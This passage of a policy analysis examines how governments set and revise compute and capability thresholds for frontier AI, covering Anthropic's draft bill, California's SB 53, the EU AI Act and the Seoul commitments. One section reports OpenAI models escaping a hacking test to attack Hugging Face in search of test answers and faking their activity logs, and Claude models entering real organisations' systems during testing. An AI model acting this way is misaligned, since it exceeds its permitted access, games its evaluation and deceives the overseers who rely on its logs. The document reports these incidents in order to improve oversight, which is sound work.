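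### Independent researchers

Independent researchers have no model to sell and can usually say what they like. Their scrutiny does change conclusions, but it depends on access. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans could reinterpret the laboratory trial only because they had the participants' notebooks. Most outside researchers get the same version of a model as any customer, with its safeguards on, and the terms of service usually forbid trying to extract dangerous material from it. They also can't see classified threat assessments, so they may spend months testing for a step that real attackers can already manage.

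Anthropic's framework would give an evaluator the unredacted risk report, the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. Anyone with access to a model version without safeguards would need security that matches the harm a thief could do with it. This condition is reasonable but expensive, and a university group might have to turn down the access. Government or pooled industry money, both of which the framework suggests as funding for evaluators, could pay for the security.

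Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since gone further and proposed embedding evaluators in companies, with access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this is one of five principles for AI legislation in an essay he published on 30 November, which also warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Embedded evaluators would help most with unreleased models, since an outsider who can only ask questions must know a model exists before asking about it.

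### Anthropic's draft bill

Developers have so much of the expertise that lawmakers ask them for help with drafting, so the companies help write the rules that govern them. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices, and critics on opposing sides attacked it.

The first complaint was that the bill covered too many companies. It would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, wrote that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he said on 30 November that the threshold was about 100 times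 lower than the 10^27 operations used to train leading models, and that large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the June framework, limits the rules to companies that meet the compute test and also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Sacks would be right if compute were the only test, because many start-ups can afford a run of 10^25 operations, and it gets cheaper every year. Under the framework, a start-up that raised $50 million and spent $7 million of it on one training run would be exempt. If the bill keeps the revenue or spending test, the companies it eventually covers will be large ones, such as a big software firm that trains its own models.

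The comparison with 10^27 is also weak. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that much compute, so the threshold is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggests.

There is much more evidence for the second complaint, that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the conditions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

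Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said, and that the court would defer to neither. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

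Commerce, the party with the least information, would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, using evidence that is mostly inside the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that the government's only source of information there would probably be an evaluator chosen by the developer. That evaluator would need no licence and could certify itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

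### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days after the leak, in a response Mowshowitz quotes at length. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company would rewrite the clause overriding state laws to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does.

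Cimino defended the harm threshold by saying it came straight from California law. The numbers do come from SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks that large developers must plan for and report on, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may act. SB 53 also covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, whereas the draft requires one that is foreseeable and imminent. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen over the next year would meet California's definition, but a court might well find that the risk was not imminent. Cimino did say it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

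He also compared the court procedure to emergency powers in workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that the government needs to act at least that quickly on AI because some mistakes can't be undone. He would have the government take the model down first and argue afterwards. Anthropic's own framework had suggested a similar approach, a provisional block that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

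On other points too, the draft was weaker than the framework it was supposed to represent:

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate | Evaluators who meet published standards, possibly with a licence | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who pays them | Government or pooled funding, to keep them independent | The developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
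| Who can block a model | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns, though he says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research. He also describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. That position gives a company a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, but not to want the judge told about only one side's losses, so self-interest seems the likelier explanation for that clause.

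In a later post, Amodei conceded more than Cimino had. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports that he admitted Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad. He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation, and said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. He also promised to support mandatory testing and a waiting period to slow the use of AI to build its successors. Readers can judge whether Anthropic's drafting has changed from the next bill it supports.

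### Have researchers given governments anything to adopt?

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, known for his work on AI safety at OpenAI, criticised safety researchers for failing to produce standards that a government could adopt. He had a point, because researchers had spent years explaining why thresholds matter, but a legislator looking for a number and a test to put in a law would have found little beyond the compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Anterola and colleagues didn't publish their attempt at common thresholds for three companies until July, and one lucky run could determine the result of their cyber test.

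The best reply is that researchers lacked what they needed to write a usable standard. They can write "the model must not raise a novice's chance of success by more than a factor of three", but to know whether three is the right number, they need access to the strongest models with the safeguards off and a threat assessment that may be classified. Achiam's former or present colleagues at the developers control access to those models. When the EU asked independent experts to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI, they did, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025.

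That reply is only partly convincing, because the code still has each company define its own levels of unacceptable risk. A standard also needs somebody with the power to adopt it. Hashim reports that under Anthropic's October draft, Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so even a perfect proposal from researchers would have needed a new act of Congress.

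### Sharing without publishing

Much of the secrecy described here is about publication, so developers could often give a regulator what it needs by reporting training compute, internal models and near misses in confidence. Anthropic's framework would exempt incident reports from public records laws and pass them to the relevant federal agencies and national laboratories. Near misses could also be handled as they are in American aviation, where pilots can report them to NASA rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. A prompt report of an unintentional violation usually protects the pilot from a penalty. A developer would likewise be more candid with an institute that can't fine it. Whistleblower protection is a useful check, since a company can leave something out of a confidential report.

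Each developer and evaluator needs a few staff with security clearance, who could read classified threat assessments and tell their colleagues only what to test. However, the government grants and revokes clearance, so it could exclude its critics. Some reviewers should therefore work only from public evidence and be independent of the government.

A regulator that relies on secret evidence can still publish its reasons. It can state the harm it has in mind, the level of capability it considers too high, how confident it is, and which parts of the argument rest on material it can't release. Anthropic's framework would similarly have evaluators state in a published review whether they disagreed with the company's main claims and whether its redactions were justified. A formal consultation would let others object.

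Evaluators would also disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't change the incentives of the person writing it. Paying evaluators regardless of the result, as even the October draft required, means they don't have to write a favorable report to collect their fee, but they may still write one to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would lower its chance of being hired again from 90% to 50%. The report would reduce its expected income the following year by $800,000, although this year's fee was guaranteed.

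The evaluator loses that money only because the developer chooses whom to hire. The framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay them. There are so few qualified evaluators today that a developer would keep drawing the same ones, so for this to work, the government would also have to fund new evaluators to get started.

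## Through what procedures do governments and researchers set thresholds together?

Governments have procedures for setting a compute threshold, changing it, or extending the rules to a model that falls below it. Researchers take part in most of these procedures, nearly always as advisers. No government appears to have carried out the whole method described earlier, which starts with a harm and ends with a compute threshold calibrated on tested models.

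| Procedure | Who proposes | Who is consulted | Who decides | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California working group, 2024–25 | Academics chosen by the Governor | Outside reviewers and the public | Legislature and Governor | Nine months to report, a year to a law | Advice behind SB 53 |
| California yearly review | Department of Technology | Anyone, through an online form | Legislature and Governor | Seven months from close of input to deadline | First report due 1 January 2027 |
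| California safety report, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Four experts and the emergency office | Legislature and Governor | About two months | Proposals, then bills in December |
| EU change to the 10^25 threshold | European Commission | Experts from member states | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months after adoption | No change so far |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs | Nearly 1,000 participants | Commission endorses, companies choose to sign | About ten months | A common method, no common threshold |
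| US Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Department | Other departments and the public | Commerce Department | Unfinished after 15 months | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | "Trusted actors", including governments | Each company | Nine months to the deadline | Company safety frameworks |

### California's expert group

CalMatters reports that Governor Newsom formed a working group of academics in autumn 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. The group published a draft in March 2025 and took comments on it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed with the draft that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were better for now than thresholds based on the developer. But it wanted the group to say more about revision, which it called "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". LawAI warned that without revision, a law may soon stop covering the systems it was written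 for.

The Governor of California (2025) released the final version of the report by Bommasani and colleagues on 17 June. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The experts most clearly influenced the amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took from their report that July. These would require developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. To protect start-ups, the committee also added a revenue test of $100 million, which legislators later raised to $500 million. The compute threshold of 10^26 was already in the vetoed bill, so it did not come from the experts.

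Legislators also changed their minds about who should update the definitions. The July draft let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Under the law they passed, a state agency reviews the definitions each year and makes recommendations, but only a new law can change the definitions. This protects companies from arbitrary changes by an official, but it also makes the threshold, which LawAI wanted legislators to keep updating, about as hard to change as any other part of the statute.

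Few people can give this kind of advice. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and a dozen others, is a guide to implementing SB 53 that treats the choice of which companies to cover as still open. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the 2025 working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make their advice wrong, but a government that refused to consult anyone who might later work for a developer would have few people left to ask.

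### The yearly review

The Department of Technology's first recommendations to the Legislature are due in January. The state's register of agency reports lists a new deadline every January until 2039 in its entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Three of the five considerations in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* favour training compute as the measure, because they call for a definition that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. A developer can't run a capability test before the model exists, and an uplift trial in a laboratory is complicated. The department could still recommend a capability test, but it would have to argue against those three considerations.

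The department might have to recommend changing the definition anyway, because the definition is also supposed to cover frontier models. If the department accepts Anthropic's December disclosure, the present definition does not cover them, and the department should recommend either a lower threshold or a second criterion.

The California Department of Technology may not be able to take such evidence into account. It collected input through an online form, held information sessions on how to use it, and said it would review only submissions that arrived before 1 June 2026. That deadline fell before the Hugging Face hack in July and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. The department also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information, and said it might publish every response with the sender's name. Publishing responses is good for openness, but the ban on confidential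 information prevents developers from submitting the most useful evidence they have, a list of their models with the actual training compute for each.

The timetable is slow for this technology. Suppose the Legislature receives the report in January 2027 and passes a new definition that year. An ordinary California law takes effect the following 1 January, so the new threshold would apply from the start of 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking input. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, then over 19 months it falls by a factor of:

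10^(19/12) ≈ 38

A capability that needed 10^26 operations when the form closed would need about 2.6 × 10^24 by then, well below even the EU's threshold. At the slower 2024 rate of 2.8-fold a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 5. Legislators can put a law into effect immediately only with a two-thirds vote.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must also give the Legislature an anonymised yearly summary of whistleblower reports from AI companies. These summaries may be better evidence about the definitions than the online form, because employees know things the public doesn't.

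### Why the Hugging Face hack went unreported

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions in four days, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI did not have to report the incident to California, though not because of the compute threshold.

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He meant the threshold for a critical safety incident, which depends on what happened and how much harm it did. The hearing's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), describes the hack and the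 law, including the 10^26 figure. It doesn't conclude that the hack escaped the law because of that figure, and it recommends no change.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons the law did not apply to the incident. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and this one did neither. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

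The first reason is solid. The second is more doubtful, because the statute's exclusion belongs to a clause about models that deceive their own developer, and it applies only to evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI was testing for hacking. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems very close to deceiving the developer outside such an evaluation. The state would still have had to find that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow testified two weeks before the report came out, so he may not have had the evidence to consider the question.

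Wiener thinks his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill also used a threshold of 10^26, so if he is right, this is further evidence that the compute threshold wasn't the problem. Lowering it to 10^25 while keeping the same definition of an incident would not have made the hack reportable.

Other cases also fell outside the law. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the August hearing, records Kyla Guru of Anthropic saying that the company reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs after the OpenAI incident and found three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic published these cases voluntarily, and legislators depend on such disclosures for much of what they know about near misses. The hearing's first panel consisted of one person from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

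Some of the pressure for change has come from the companies. Constantin (2026) reports that in August, after a hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed.

### The November report and the bills that followed

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom ordered a second expert review in September 2026. The Government Operations Agency published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its four outside advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three professors who study AI or technology policy: Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Reich has also advised the US AI Safety Institute. The agency also consulted the Office of Emergency Services, whose officials had found the hack unreportable.

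The Governor of California's proposals include wider incident reporting and verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, the changes most relevant to the Hugging Face case. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. None of the proposals sets a new compute threshold. The baseline standards are supposed to apply to all AI companies, and if the Legislature took this literally, compute would not affect who has to meet them.

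Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators from January on the recommendations, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 before then, on 7 December. The bill would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 operations and place evaluators inside companies, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. He says that AB 1 and a companion bill, SB 27, carry out the report's recommendations and in some places go further, so the lower threshold may well have come from the legislators rather than the report. The EU uses the same threshold and Anthropic has recommended it. It would probably cover many of the Claude models that fall below 10^26.

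SB 27 is more aggressive. It would limit the share of its compute that a company can use for AI research and development, make the company wait before using a new model for that work, and possibly restrict how fast capabilities advance. The government would decide how the limits change over time. Attorney General Rob Bonta's department and the advocacy group Encode co-sponsor both bills. Encode employs Nathan Calvin, who has criticized Anthropic's draft bill.

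The bills came about three months after Newsom's order, much less time than the yearly review will need. That speed meant relying on four advisers, who can't cover virology, network security and the economics of training runs between them. It also meant that legislators proposed a new threshold before the deadline for the official study of whether the old one needed changing. They can still amend AB 1 when the department reports, and it would be sensible to use the faster procedure first and the slower one to revise its result.

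### The European Commission's powers

The Commission can change its threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. If either objects, the change does not take effect. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way, so it could in principle write a capability test into the rules.

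This procedure is faster than California's and leaves elected bodies with a veto. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and so far it has not changed the number.

It can also deal with models one at a time. To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission looks at criteria in an annex to the Act, among them:

- the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data;
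- the results of capability tests;
- how many people and businesses use it.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion measures reach rather than ability, so it could cover a popular but fairly ordinary model. The capability tests matter more for the cases that worried Hooker and Cohere. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which outscored the large Llama model with a tenth of the compute, would have been a natural candidate for those tests when it was released.

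The scientific panel gives independent researchers a formal role in this. Its members can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should be classified as having systemic risk. They must give reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to act. If the panel lacks information it needs, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer. No other procedure described here gives outside experts a comparable way to obtain a company's private evidence, though they get it only if the Commission agrees.

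A developer whose model is above the threshold must argue for an exemption when it notifies the Commission. If the Commission rejects the argument, it designates the model. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Six months is a large part of a frontier model's useful life, so a small company might replace a wrongly designated model before it could get the designation removed.

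None of these powers over individual models seems to have led to a public decision so far. That isn't very surprising, because the Commission's enforcement powers are new and it has few people to use them. The lack of public cases is especially weak evidence that developers haven't objected, since a company that has persuaded the Commission that its model is harmless has no obvious reason to publicize that the model was ever in doubt.

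Researchers have been more involved in the parts of the system that the Commission has used. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, commissioned the 2025 studies of compute thresholds and modified models. The Commission also held a public consultation in spring 2025 before it settled on 10^23 operations and the one-third rule for modifications.

### The code of practice

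To draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others took part. The work began at the end of September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, took written comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them more influence than ordinary participants but also let the chairs find out what companies could measure.

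The safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must address: biological, chemical and similar weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do, and say which tier it considers unacceptable. So the participants agreed on the risks and the form of the thresholds but left each company to set the levels.

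That was probably the most they could have got. A chair can't get a thousand people to agree on a pass mark for a virology test, and a company that disliked the mark could refuse to sign. Meta refused to sign even the current code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show compliance another way.

The code makes it easier to set a common threshold later. Once several companies have stated their tiers for the same risk in measurable terms, the Commission can compare them and ask the most permissive company to explain its choice. Anterola and colleagues had to make this comparison from the outside, using company policies that weren't written for comparison.

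### Washington's unfinished procedures

Under President Biden's executive order, the Secretary of Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence when setting and updating the technical conditions for reporting. On paper, this procedure does the most to involve people who understand the danger, because the Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and the Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence agencies.

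The consultation did not visibly change the thresholds. The Commerce Department gave the public 30 days to comment on its proposed rule, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order. A threshold that exists only by executive order can be revoked in a day, while California's has remained in place even though almost everyone's opinion of it has changed.

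In November 2024, under the Biden administration, the US AI Safety Institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate research and testing of advanced models in areas such as nuclear, biological and chemical security and cyberattack. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. Such a group could do the technical work behind a threshold, from writing the attack scenario to testing the model and judging what the result means, without showing classified material to a company. But the taskforce had no authority to set a threshold and doesn't appear to have proposed one.

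The institute became CAISI in June 2025. It is the federal government's main contact for companies that want their models tested, and it evaluates capabilities that matter to national security, mostly under voluntary agreements. It also examines foreign models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, which requires no permission. But CAISI can't tell a company what level of capability is too high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan that a frontier developer published in June 2026 to make CAISI the government's leading institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. The plan would also write the existing state laws into federal law and stop states from going further.

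The three main bills in Congress would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, so Commerce would probably set or revise any thresholds in them. Only the FRONTIER Act, in its July text, has a clear procedure for doing this, and it only allows thresholds to be raised. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the version of the act Representative Lori Trahan outlined in November adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. That version still sets no binding safety standards.

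The other two would give the regulator more to decide. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Whoever judged the applications would in effect set a capability threshold, because other companies would learn from a refusal roughly what is too dangerous to release. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators would work inside the companies and see unreleased models, which would fix CAISI's biggest handicap. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's current estimate, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

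### What companies and countries promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a few more joined later. The signatories included American, European, Korean, Emirati and Chinese firms, a wider range than any law covers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them enough. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

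The companies were to define these thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give examples of situations that would be intolerable. This reverses the usual roles, since the government advises on the company's decision, and nobody has to check whether the company asked for advice.

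The commitments changed what companies publish. In early 2023, no developer had capability thresholds; METR has since counted nine that do. But several companies now make their promises to pause depend on what competitors do, which is hard to reconcile with the text they signed in Seoul. They can do this without penalty because the commitments are voluntary.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to work together to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Schuett and colleagues conducted their survey between the two summits. The Paris summit produced no common thresholds. Its organisers had shifted the emphasis towards investment and public benefit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even the general declaration.

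CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the Seoul commitments with American state laws and the EU code. It finds that they broadly agree on governance methods but differ on what to govern, including how large a model has to be to be covered. Details also vary within shared methods. For example, RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while deadlines in California and the EU depend on the incident's severity. These differences are a modest nuisance for companies, and countries could agree on a capability threshold without first resolving all of them.

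### Joint tests between institutes

The institutes have made more progress on testing. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK's AI Security Institute as coordinator. The members compare methods of measurement and have no mandate to decide how much danger is acceptable.

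Their first joint exercise, before the San Francisco meeting, used the 405-billion-parameter Llama model from the earlier examples. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its performance in several languages, none of which is a capability of concern. They wanted to see whether institutes that ran the same test would get the same result, and found that small differences in setup affected the scores. A second exercise, in early 2025, looked at safeguards in ten languages.

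The third exercise, in July 2025, was more relevant to setting thresholds. Members tested AI agents, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain on cyberattack. They found that results depended on choices such as how many attempts an agent gets, how many tokens it can use and how much randomness the tester allows in its answers. Anterola and colleagues proposed a fixed token budget for The Last Ones for the same reason. The institutes could agree on a token budget, number of attempts and set of tools without any new legal powers. Until they do, testers in London and Singapore could test the same model against the same capability threshold and disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

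## How can a threshold be kept current without leaving developers guessing?

A developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know whether the law will cover the finished model. A fixed threshold is the easiest way to give it an answer, but such a threshold soon covers the wrong models, so a regulator has good reason to keep changing it. This conflict was milder when training compute was a better guide to a model's capabilities. As Caputo (2025) explains, regulators could then roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the resources that went into it, and prepare for them.

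Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. A regulator could avoid the dilemma by judging each model as it arrives, but then developers can't plan. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. If so, officials can respond quickly to a new danger, but a developer finds out whether its model is acceptable only after paying to develop it.

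### How much changes between reviews

The time horizons of AI models double about every 3.6 months, Kinniment and colleagues estimate. Between one yearly review and the next, they therefore grow by a factor of:

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If a panel met when the best public models could complete 27-hour tasks, by its next meeting they could complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If the panel met every three months, task length would grow about 1.8-fold between meetings.

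Reviewing thresholds more often only helps if decisions take effect quickly. Suppose reviews are R months apart, and D months pass between the last evidence the reviewers accept and the day a new number applies. The evidence behind that number will be R + D months old just before the next one replaces it. California reviews its definitions every year, and on the timetable in the previous section a new definition would take 19 months to apply, so the evidence could be 31 months old. Time horizons would grow about 390-fold in that time if the trend held, but it may well not hold.

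Reviewing the threshold every six months would reduce the 390-fold change to about 120-fold. Keeping the yearly review but cutting the delay to three months would reduce it to 18-fold. California's delay in turning evidence into law is therefore a bigger problem than the yearly review interval.

### Changing the number

A fixed number with a periodic review, as in California, is the easiest design for developers to plan around. They can work out months ahead whether a model will cross the threshold, and they know when the number might change. The design fails when the review is late or the legislature ignores the result, and it can also fail if reviewers only ever adjust the number. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers be able to replace the measure itself, because no compute threshold will work if training compute stops indicating how dangerous a model is.

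An agency can act faster than a legislature. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, with a board approving each change. The European Commission has a similar power but hasn't yet used it to change the 10^25 figure, so giving an agency the power doesn't guarantee that it will revise the threshold.

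The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two changes in legal doctrine that could also make it harder for American federal agencies to update a threshold. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and they expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. If Congress wants an agency to be able to lower a threshold or replace compute with another measure, it should say so explicitly.

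Congress could also make the agency's changes more predictable by capping each one at, say, a factor of ten, requiring three months' notice, and letting any run that has already started finish under the old threshold. Developers would then know the range in which the next threshold could fall.

The threshold could instead follow a formula, falling each year at the same rate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. This is similar to the "effective compute" that Heim and Koessler considered in 2024, and apparently no law in force uses it. Developers would like the certainty of being able to calculate the threshold for any future date. But the rate is hard to choose. Starting from 10^26 operations in January 2027, a threshold that fell tenfold a year would reach 10^23, the EU's line for general-purpose models, by January 2030. At the 2024 estimate of 2.8-fold a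 year, it would be 4.6 × 10^24, or 46 times higher.

The actual rate of efficiency gains can also change after the legislature has written a rate into the formula. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If efficiency gains also doubled in speed, a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability would become a hundredfold one, and a threshold indexed to the old rate would be ten times too high after one year. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and no formula written today would be much use after that.

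### Following the leaders

Some designs set the threshold relative to other models. The simplest covers any training run that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, which keeps the number of covered models fairly steady. However, developers can't know where the threshold will be when they finish training, because a competitor may be secretly training a model with more compute. An outsider would need reliable compute figures from every leading company to check where the threshold is.

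Brundage and colleagues instead compare abilities, counting a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition requires a model to outperform every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months.

The Forum's version gives developers advance warning. If a company plans to release a model in six months, the older models it will have to beat have already been out for at least six months, so it can look up their scores today. It still can't be sure how its own model will score.

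Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown in general capabilities would leave very few systems in scope, while a burst of progress would bring in many. Neither change would necessarily reflect much of a change in danger. A model that can break into a hardened network in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, when it may be too far behind the best models to count as frontier. A specialised biological model could be dangerous but score badly on general tests from the start. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that meeting any one of them would bring a system into scope.

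### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies rather than models because companies change more slowly. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company knows its own budget, so it would rarely have to guess whether the law applies to it.

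American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a medicine changes little once it is on the market. They supervise banks as institutions, because financial products change constantly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. AI developers seem more like banks in this respect, since they keep updating their models and use them internally before releasing them.

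An entity-based threshold also avoids some problems with counting compute and models. If a model keeps learning after release, its training compute keeps growing, and it might cross a compute threshold months after customers started using it. If a developer keeps modifying a model, someone has to decide when it becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on everything they are training, storing or offering, so the law wouldn't need to define when a modified model counts as new.

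A company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is manageable, because labour and banking law already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

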